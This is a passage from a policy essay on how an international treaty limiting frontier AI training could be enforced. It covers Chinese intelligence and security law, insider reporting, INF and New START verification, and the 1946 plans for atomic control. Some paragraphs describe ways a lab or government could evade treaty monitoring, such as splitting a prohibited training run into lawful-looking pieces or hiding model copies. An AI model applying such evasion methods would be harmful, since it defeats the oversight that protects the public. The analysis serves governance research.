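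Anthropic was also free to discuss the dispute publicly. Amodei explained the refusal, which won the company allies and sympathy from customers, and Judge Lin relied heavily on what Trump and Hegseth posted in reply. A government with a covert project would classify its demand and avoid insulting the company in public. The company might then be unable to tell its own staff why it was in court, and the judge would have much less evidence of an improper motive.

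Like the National Security Agency in Qwest's time, the Pentagon also had other suppliers, and Hegseth told Amodei so at the February meeting. One company's refusal can deprive the state of the best model or research team, but a covert project needs only one capable lab to agree. If a treaty's implementing law withdrew section 4557's protection for prohibited training, every American lab would have the same legal reason to refuse, and the government could not simply turn to the most willing one. A long limitation period would help, because the administration that gave the order would be unlikely to prosecute anyone for obeying it. The President could still pardon everyone involved before leaving office.

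## Chinese law and party control over private AI companies

Anthropic fought the American government in two courts and explained its refusal to the public. A private AI company in China, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, could hardly do either. Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services, the Communist Party has organizations inside most large firms, and officials have reportedly begun to decide which AI researchers may travel abroad. Yet private companies built most of China's leading models, and Beijing has so far left those companies in private hands. Their owners and staff still have a lot to lose, but the Chinese government has even more control than the American government over whether they lose it.

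### Who may ask for help, and what a company must do

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is the statute that foreigners cite most often. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation in Tanner, 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*) and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help.

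The state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence all have this power. With the right papers, their officers may enter restricted premises, question people and read a company's files. For urgent tasks, they may also requisition its communications equipment and buildings. Mayors and industry ministries have no such power under this law. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, nobody outside the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, directs military intelligence. A lab could not expect a civilian ministry to overrule a military request.

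People who help are entitled to protection if somebody threatens them or their families, and to compensation for lost property. The law contains no immunity from lawsuits or prosecution like the one in the American Defense Production Act. A Chinese company would probably not need such immunity at home, because prosecutors and courts work under party leadership and are unlikely to take up a case against a project the leadership wants.

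Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days in detention, and serious obstruction can be a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Tanner notes that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. Article 27 allows a company to report an agency that exceeds its powers. But Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it, and thinks the company might have to complain to the agency itself. An ordinary lawsuit would face another obstacle because Chinese courts are barred from hearing administrative cases about acts of state in defense and foreign affairs.

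### Mobilization, data and state secrets

Ordering a lab to train a larger model is not obviously "intelligence work", but the National Security Law of 2015 imposes a duty to assist that does not depend on an intelligence purpose. According to China Justice Observer's summary, the law requires citizens and organizations to give "necessary support and assistance" to the security organs, the police and "relevant military organs".

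The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 is China's closest equivalent to the Defense Production Act. Once the legislature's standing committee has decided to mobilize and the president has issued the order, the state may requisition civilian resources, presumably including data centers, and assign military production to companies. Owners have to comply, and the state has to return what it can and pay compensation. A public mobilization order would not suit a covert project, but if the country faces a direct threat, an emergency clause lets the cabinet and the Central Military Commission take the same measures at once, as long as they report to the standing committee.

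The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to hand over data when the police or state security agencies need it to protect national security or investigate crimes. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible sum for a large lab. The law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval.

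The state secrets law, which the legislature revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defense. Officials could therefore classify a lab's research without buying the lab, as officials in the United States could. People with access to secrets need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions continue for a time after they leave the job.

### The dispute over Article 7

Many American analysts read Article 7 as a general duty to obey. The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, wrote that the law compels private entities to cooperate. The Jamestown Foundation (2024) wrote that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has "no practical means, legal or otherwise, to resist" party pressure. Both were arguing that TikTok threatened the United States. NCSC (2023), the American government's counterintelligence center, warned more cautiously that Chinese security laws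 "may" compel the Chinese staff of American firms to help.

The narrower reading relies on the words "according to law". On this view, Article 7 only states a principle, and an agency needs a specific legal power for each demand. Article 8 also requires intelligence work to respect human rights and lawful interests, and Article 11 describes it as gathering information about foreign threats. Tanner, who is closer to the broad reading, reports that the drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help but kept "organizations". Chinese officials defend a limited version of the narrow reading. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organizations must assist intelligence work but said China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad, according to the Financial Times.

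The telecommunications manufacturer Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the authorities could not compel Huawei to build spying tools into its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, found the opinion unconvincing. As quoted in *Huawei*, he objected that the Chinese state "does not recognize any limits to government power" and has many forms of pressure besides prosecution. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* also questions Zhong Lun's independence, since the firm's managing partner was also its deputy party secretary.

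Neither side can point to a demand under Article 14. No agency is known to have published one, and no company is known to have contested one in court. Practice under other powers is better documented. In 2004, thirteen years before the intelligence law existed, state security officers asked Yahoo for information about the account of Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a summary of a censorship order to a website in New York. Yahoo complied, and a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

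Chinese companies have sometimes refused requests from weaker state-backed bodies. According to press reports in 2019, Alibaba and Tencent would not give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. But in November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market debut of Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was to start. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, had criticized the regulators in a speech the month before. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after the internet regulator suggested it wait. Within days the regulator ordered DiDi's app out of Chinese app stores, and in 2022 it fined the company 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), officially for data violations.

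It seems that a large company can stall an agency for a while if the top leadership has not taken sides, but loses badly once the leadership has. These cases did not depend on the wording of Article 7. The narrow reading is probably the better account of what the text requires, but the broad one better predicts what a lab would do if Beijing told it to continue a prohibited training run.

### Party committees, small shareholdings and scarce chips

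Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party organizations, and the party's constitution calls for one in any enterprise with at least three party members. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private firm, its formal role is weaker and is mostly to supervise compliance with the law and party policy. ByteDance has such a committee, and the Heritage Foundation says current and former officials hold positions in the company, but neither fact shows who made any particular decision. A committee does give officials a way to pass on instructions without a written order, which would make it harder for another country in a treaty to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

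The state also buys small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director cannot outvote the other two, but can read the board's papers and tell the government what they contain.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Chinese approach "state steering". State enterprises build large computing platforms, and the government buys and leases computing services, sets standards and evaluates models. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce, so a lab's access to computing power depends partly on officials' goodwill. But steering has limits. In August 2025 the press reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips,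 and that the company returned to Nvidia chips after persistent technical problems. DeepSeek did not confirm the reports.

An official who controls scarce chips can punish a lab without a hearing or publicity. That would help deter a private company from violating the treaty, but in a state-directed project the same official would be supplying the chips.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing has held off nationalizing AI labs mainly because a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. It might reconsider if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or if an American lab crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then it would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions, which would give it control while the lab still looked private.

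The Cairo Review also finds no evidence of deep military involvement by Chinese AI labs, in contrast to Anthropic and OpenAI. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, but published no proof. The army's use of DeepSeek's models would not prove that the company was helping, because anyone can download them.

### Travel limits on AI staff

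The evidence for travel restrictions is uneven. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report of 26 May, based on unnamed sources, that some founders, researchers and executives in advanced AI, including at Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. The industry ministry and the two companies did not respond to Bloomberg, and *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also reported that researchers had to surrender their passports to their employers, but the Bloomberg report describes that practice only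 for state enterprises and party officials.

Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. According to a newspaper report cited by ThePrint, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during an investigation of the deal.

Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates a regulation in force since 15 September. The regulation lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar citizens from leaving China if they have violated technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for a ban, and officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security. Song and Guan, two lawyers at a Chinese firm, point out that the regulation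 requires a violation, creates no general approval system, and does not allow a ban solely because of someone's job or employer. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from a Japanese trade-control body, treats the regulation as a basis for exit bans on security grounds even without a violation of specific rules, but the text does not support that reading for technology cases.

Bloomberg's next report, two weeks after the regulation took effect, does not fit that description. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips, though this was not a blanket ban and its scope was unclear. If the reports are accurate, officials are relying on means other than the new regulation. An older law already lets central departments stop anyone whose departure might harm national security, and an informal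 warning may be enough for an executive who needs the government's goodwill. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that the offenses covered by the new regulation "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

### Violations that Beijing did not order

Local officials' interests often differ from the central government's. Their careers have long depended partly on growth and investment, and a successful lab brings both. In March 2025, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, an AI company based in Beijing. A city that owns part of a lab has a reason to be lenient when inspecting the lab's data center.

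The closest precedent is the case of Xiao Yi, the party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, who gave subsidies and electricity to a cryptocurrency mining company from 2017 to 2021, against national policy. According to state television, the company ran more than 160,000 machines and at one point used about a tenth of the city's electricity. Local officials falsified statistics and relabeled the company's power use to hide the mining. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for taking bribes and abusing his power.

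Some local governments also cheated on the national clean-air plan of 2013–2017, underreporting emissions and disabling air monitors until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. In 2018 a court sentenced the former head of the environment bureau in Linfen, a coal city, to two years in prison for having monitors tampered with about a hundred times.

Labs may evade Beijing's rules without any local help. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) repeats a report that the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, on the unproven suspicion that they passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Under a treaty, a lab might split a training run into pieces that each fall below the limit and merge the results afterward, while the regulator sees only the paperwork for the pieces.

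If a mayor knowingly sheltered such a lab, China would be legally responsible for the mayor's actions, since local authorities are organs of the state. But domestic deterrents would still work, because Beijing could prosecute both the mayor and the lab's managers, as it did in Fuzhou and Linfen. The main weakness is that Beijing might not find the lab in time, since Xiao protected his miners for about four years and an AI project might need much less.

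Other parties to the treaty would at first know only that a violation had occurred in China. They might restart their own development in response to a project that Beijing would have closed if it had known about it. It would therefore make sense to give Beijing the evidence and a short deadline before retaliating. Prompt arrests would suggest that Beijing had not ordered the work but would not prove it, because a government caught running its own project could blame a mayor, as Pakistan blamed Khan.

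### What an insider could report, and to whom

An employee in a Chinese lab would be safest reporting a violation that Beijing wanted to stop. The authorities reward some reports of this kind, and since 2021 the market regulator has offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for tips about serious violations in its field. If China had written an AI treaty into its own law, an engineer who told a central regulator that a lab was hiding a training run would be helping the state enforce that law. The engineer might still lose their job or face pressure from local officials.

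If the central government had ordered the run, reporting it to anyone inside China would be unsafe. The intelligence law promises confidentiality to people who report abuses by intelligence agencies and forbids retaliation against them. But whoever received the report could be part of the same chain of command, and Article 29 of the law punishes anyone who leaks secrets connected with intelligence work.

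Going to the press has occasionally worked. In 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote to two broadcasters that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients with SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, than the health ministry admitted. They did not use his letter, but *Time* magazine obtained it, and within weeks the health minister and the mayor of Beijing had lost their posts. The leadership had decided that the cover-up was doing more harm than disclosure would. The following year Jiang wrote to party leaders about the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and the army detained him for several weeks.

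Reporting to a foreign government or a treaty body would be an insider's most dangerous choice. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) defines espionage to include illegally providing documents or data related to national security, even if they are not state secrets. The criminal code allows five to ten years in prison for passing secrets or intelligence abroad, and life in especially serious cases. An insider may also be unable to tell what is secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist, was sentenced to eight years in prison in 2010 over an oil industry database that officials had reportedly classified only after he arranged its sale.

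Leaving first would help only people who could get out and did not need to return. Pasechnik escaped the Soviet program on a business trip, but a Chinese researcher who needs approval for each trip may never get that chance. If the reports about families are correct, some researchers would also have to leave a spouse or children behind. Those who speak abroad and later go home risk being barred from leaving again. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, notes that the new exit rules let officials impose such a ban for up to three years over illegal acts abroad that endanger national security, and that embassies and provincial governments may judge what people did there.

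A treaty's whistleblower channel would therefore have to work from inside China, and Chinese law would have to exempt its users from the secrecy and espionage rules. The Data Security Law offers a limited starting point, because it requires officials to handle foreign requests for data under the treaties China has joined. But a Chinese authority would still have to approve each transfer, so an insider would need a separate right to report without permission.

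## The INF Treaty and New START, which limited weapons only states could hold

Whistleblowers, customers and prosecutors played almost no part in enforcing the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. Private companies built many of the American missiles, but only for the government, and no company on either side could have assembled a secret missile force. Any deterrent to cheating had to come from the other government. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START, which took effect in 2011, are therefore a test of whether a treaty can work without corporate deterrents. Each worked for at least ten years before Russia stopped complying with it.

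### Missiles sawed up in front of inspectors

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Crews burned, crushed, blew up or sawed apart the missiles while inspectors from the other country watched.

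The treaty text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), also gave each side 13 years of short-notice inspections. Each side could carry out 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. These inspections covered only the bases and support sites that the treaty listed, and excluded missile factories.

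Inspectors continuously watched the gates of one factory in each country. Up to 30 Americans were stationed at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors were stationed at a plant in Utah that had helped make the American Pershing II. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes how the Soviet team in Utah checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. Votkinsk needed watching because it still assembled a permitted long-range missile, one stage of which looked like part of an SS-20.

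Each side monitored the rest of the other's country by national technical means, mainly satellites. Neither could interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. For up to three years, either side could also ask the other to open the garage roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to roll the missiles into the open, where they had to stay until twelve hours after the request.

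The INF Treaty contained no penalties for violations. A party that suspected cheating could call a meeting of a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, or withdraw on six months' notice.

### New START's declarations and spot checks

New START limited each side's long-range weapons to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

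Twice a year each side declared how many of these weapons it had and where they were. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side had to notify the other, usually within days, when it moved one to another base or took it out of service. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered. As in the INF Treaty, neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its forces from them.

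These measures worked better together. A satellite photograph of a missile proves little if the owner may have hundreds, but it can prove a violation if the owner has declared none at that base. The hosts also could not know which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false figure might be discovered. By early 2023 the two countries had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

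### Why a small violation did not pay

Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave the Senate a practical standard for verification in 1988. Verification had to catch any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit, but it could miss lesser violations.

A few hidden missiles would not have met that threshold, because each side had other ways to hit the same targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that former secretary of state Henry Kissinger told senators that Soviet long-range missiles and aircraft could hit the SS-20's targets. A large hidden force would have mattered more, but it would have needed bases, crews and test flights that satellites could see. Cheating on that scale would have given the other side reason to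 rebuild its own missiles. That was a serious threat to the Soviet Union, because the Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes.

Gan's condition for deterrence, with payoffs C for cooperation, T for a successful secret advance and R for an open race, makes the logic more exact. It can be rewritten as

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

where p is the chance of timely detection. Suppose a few hidden missiles are worth 1 unit more than compliance, and an open arms race is worth 4 units less. Then T − R is 5, and a 20 percent chance of detection is enough. If the secret weapon were worth 16 units more than compliance, the required chance would be 16/20, or 80 percent.

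The Soviet Union might have complied in the early years even without deterrence, because its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. A clearer case comes from another treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defenses. In 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where that treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space. American officials kept raising the matter and said they would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until it was resolved. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. One government had made another reverse a violation without help from courts or customers, but it took seven years and a change of Soviet leadership.

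### The 9M729, a missile tested in two halves

The INF inspections ended in May 2001. By the mid-2000s, according to American intelligence, Russia had probably begun to develop the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. The inspections might have missed it even if they had continued, because the gate monitoring applied only to plants that made ballistic missiles.

Russia disguised the tests by using a treaty exception that allowed a party to test a naval or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a briefing from November 2018, explains that Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, which was lawful for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers, which was lawful for a short-range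 one. Only someone who knew that both series of tests used the same missile could see the violation.

American intelligence noticed the tests in 2008 but took years to work this out. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013, and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether officials had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. The evidence was hard to interpret, which is a good explanation for the delay before 2011 but a weaker one for the delay afterward.

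Russia denied the American allegations, asked how the United States knew, and accused it of violations of its own. The most serious of these accusations concerned American launchers in Romania, which were built for missile defense but resembled a naval launcher that could fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to do so. Russia did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until American officials published its name in late 2017. It then said that the missile's longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometers. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia had apparently deployed the first of these missiles in December 2016. The Special Verification Commission met twice, in 2016 and 2017, without resolving any of these disputes.

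In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's 9M729 missile and China, which had never joined the treaty and was building similar missiles. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729. American officials refused because a static display would not show the missile's range, and they demanded that Russia destroy it. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States test-fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the type that Russia had complained about.

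More evidence about the range came from the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian official who counted 23 launches of the 9M729 since August of that year and two in 2022. Ukrainian prosecutors said that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometers (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Ukraine is not a neutral source, but a flight of that length would be expected if the American finding is correct.

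Detection was slow but successful, since the United States made its accusation more than two years before Russia first deployed the missile. In 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, a senior American diplomat, argued that exposure was keeping Russia from deploying it. If she was right, exposure delayed deployment for only about another year.

The treaty more likely failed because Russia no longer valued it enough. In 2007 Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so it could deploy such missiles against threats from Iran, Pakistan and China. If Russia preferred an open race to compliance, R was higher than C, the right-hand side of the condition above was greater than 1, and even certain detection would not have deterred it. Russia could have withdrawn lawfully, but Coats thought it wanted to keep the United States bound while it built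 its own missiles in secret. American withdrawal took away that advantage but also freed Russia from a limit it disliked. But Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that he opposed ending the treaty, so Russia's real preference remains uncertain.

### What the sanctions on Novator achieved

Novator, the design bureau in Yekaterinburg that developed the 9M729, belongs to Almaz-Antey, a state-owned arms group. On 20 December 2017 the United States added Novator and Titan-Barrikady, another Russian arms maker, to its Entity List of restricted foreign organizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2017) required a license to send them goods or technology covered by American export rules, which officials would normally refuse. The United States said it listed the two because they had produced a missile system with a prohibited range for Russia's defense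 ministry.

The wider strategy aimed to "induce the Russian Federation to return to compliance", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Russian Companies Supporting New Cruise Missile Added to BIS Entity List* (2018). The United States offered to lift the sanctions if Russia complied, but Russia did not, and by late 2018 it had fielded several battalions of the missile.

The sanctions were unlikely to work because Novator had little left to lose. Almaz-Antey had been under American sanctions since 2014. Two months before the listing, the U.S. Department of State's *CAATSA Section 231(d) Defense and Intelligence Sectors* (2017) had named both firms as part of the Russian government's defense sector, which exposed foreign companies to sanctions for major deals with them. Novator's customer for the 9M729 was the ministry that had ordered it. Philips, by contrast, had other customers to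 protect when Dutch officials warned it against dealing with Khan's buyer.

The sanctions may have made some foreign parts harder to obtain, but there is no public evidence that they delayed the missile. Congress also asked for a report on possible sanctions against the individuals who had ordered or helped with the violation. Those sanctions would at least target people who make decisions, though they would hurt only those who want to travel or keep money abroad.

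### How New START ended

The two governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and on 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind over the next few months, withholding its own data and notifications and refusing visas to Russian inspectors.

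This reciprocity was too weak to change Russia's mind, because it withheld only information that Russia had already decided it could do without. The suspension did not stop American aid either, but it left the United States less certain about Russia's forces. Analysts can count missile silos and submarines from satellite images, but inspectors have to look inside a missile to count its warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

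In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), the Trump administration wanted talks that included China as well as Russia.

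On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports one possible opening, since Xi's statement left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it joins negotiations. No treaty now limits the size of the American or Russian arsenal.

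### Which conditions would carry over to AI

A missile is large, and a country that has sawed one in half needs a factory to replace it. The owner of a trained AI model, which is a set of numbers that fits on a few storage drives, could delete one copy in front of inspectors and hide another. The chips that train models are easier to count, but inspectors could not tell from a count what the chips had computed. A violator could also imitate Russia's two series of tests by dividing a prohibited training run into parts that each look lawful.

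The parties to an AI treaty would have less time to respond to a violation. Eight years passed between the first 9M729 tests that the United States noticed and the missile's first deployment, so a six-year investigation still ended before Russia deployed it. A prohibited training run might take only months. To meet Nitze's standard, the other parties might have to detect it, agree on the evidence and respond within weeks.

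The most disputed difference is the value of a small violation. In 2017 James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, said that the 9M729 would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Some people expect leads in AI to be similarly modest, because rivals copy each other's methods and armies adopt new technology slowly. Others expect advanced AI to speed up its own development, so that a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. In the earlier example, deterring a violation would require a 20 percent chance of detection if the lead were modest and 80 percent if it were decisive. Deterrence depends less on who is right than on what the potential violator's leaders believe, and leaders who expect a decisive lead will be much harder to deter.

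Responding in kind would also be more dangerous with AI than with missiles. The United States could answer the 9M729 with its own missiles, at some cost but with little fear that they would harm the United States. A government that feared AI enough to sign a treaty might not be willing to restart its own program, which is the problem in Gan's model. To respond quickly, it would also have to keep chips and research teams ready, which would make its own cheating easier.

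Sanctions might work better against a state AI project than they did against Novator, at least at first. Russia could build cruise missiles with its own industry, whereas most countries need imported chips to train a frontier model. A ban on chip exports could slow such a project even if its managers had no private customers and no fear of prosecution. It would have much less effect on a government that had stockpiled enough chips before it was caught, or that could make its own.

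## Proposals for public control of dangerous technology, from 1946 to 2026

The INF Treaty and New START left each government in charge of its own missiles and let the other government inspect them. In 1946 a group of American officials and scientists had rejected such an arrangement for atomic energy. They thought that governments running their own dangerous plants would never trust each other, however many inspectors they admitted, so they proposed that an international agency own the plants. Researchers and politicians have recently proposed public control of frontier AI, but most of them would give control to one government, or to one government and its allies. Public control might make a treaty easier to keep, but several of the arguments for that claim hold only if the owner is international.

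### Why the planners of 1946 did not trust inspection

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose international controls on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, led a committee to prepare the American position. The committee took its ideas mainly from a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* came out in March. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb program, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape the report.

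The consultants unanimously concluded that the first plan they considered, banning atomic bombs but allowing peaceful atomic energy under inspection, offered no prospect of security. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, so most of the work toward a bomb would be legal, and inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. Each government would have a reason to cheat first because it would suspect the others of preparing to cheat.

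They also doubted that anyone could do the inspecting. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably even students, were working. Factory owners would fear for their industrial secrets. Talented scientists would not want a job auditing other people and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and they could not look for a device whose principle they had never heard of.

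The consultants did not think private ownership would solve the problem. They objected to plants run by governments and also to those run "by private organizations under their control". This was too pessimistic about companies that a government really polices, but it fits the relationship between Junkers and the German army in the 1920s well.

The consultants proposed an international agency that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. The main benefit was a simpler test for cheating. Suppose a satellite spots a new reactor. If countries may build reactors for electricity, and one in twenty secretly serves a weapons program, the sighting means a 5 percent chance of a violation. If only the agency may build reactors, the chance is close to 100 percent. The consultants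 called this a "red light", since nobody would have to wait for evidence of what the owner meant to do with the plutonium. Running the plants would also keep the agency's staff up to date and give good scientists a reason to join.

Inspection has since worked better than the consultants expected, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and still missed its secret weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War.

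### Baruch's punishments and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch's speech of 14 June, kept the international agency but was more flexible about ownership. The agency would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and would otherwise disturb existing companies and state enterprises as little as possible.

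Baruch's main addition was punishment, which according to Carnegie Endowment (2005) went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. He wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for five offenses: possessing a bomb, possessing material ready for use in one, seizing the agency's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its license. Under his plan, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect a violator. He also suggested punishing individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials of leading Nazis, then under way. An official who ordered a violation could therefore have faced a personal penalty that no national government could cancel.

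Baruch wanted to remove the veto so that violations could be punished quickly. He estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the agency's plants, and perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret. But a vote without a veto would only have authorized punishment. Some country would still have had to carry it out, and punishing the United States or the Soviet Union could have meant war.

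Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days later. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), countries would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of signing. A committee would work out policing and sanctions separately. The United States, the only country with bombs, offered to give them up after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first.

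Gromyko also told the commission that countries would punish violators within their own borders, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July. That would not have helped if the violator was a government. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that some thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major powers had kept researching these weapons and held large stocks of them. Five days later Gromyko complained that the other delegates had misunderstood him. He said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But he insisted on keeping the veto, so the Soviet Union and the United States could each have blocked any sanctions against itself.

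On 31 December the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union later vetoed it in the Security Council. Soviet diplomats argued that the agency would override national sovereignty and could hold back a country's economic development. They had reason for concern, because the United States could expect friendly majorities in any such body. Still, a better offer might not have changed the result. Documents from Stalin's files, collected in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or desirable. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

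Meanwhile, in August 1946, the US Congress gave a new public agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. Congress did not intend public ownership to limit nuclear weapons, and it had no such effect. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs to roughly 300 by 1950.

### Who wants public control of AI, and why

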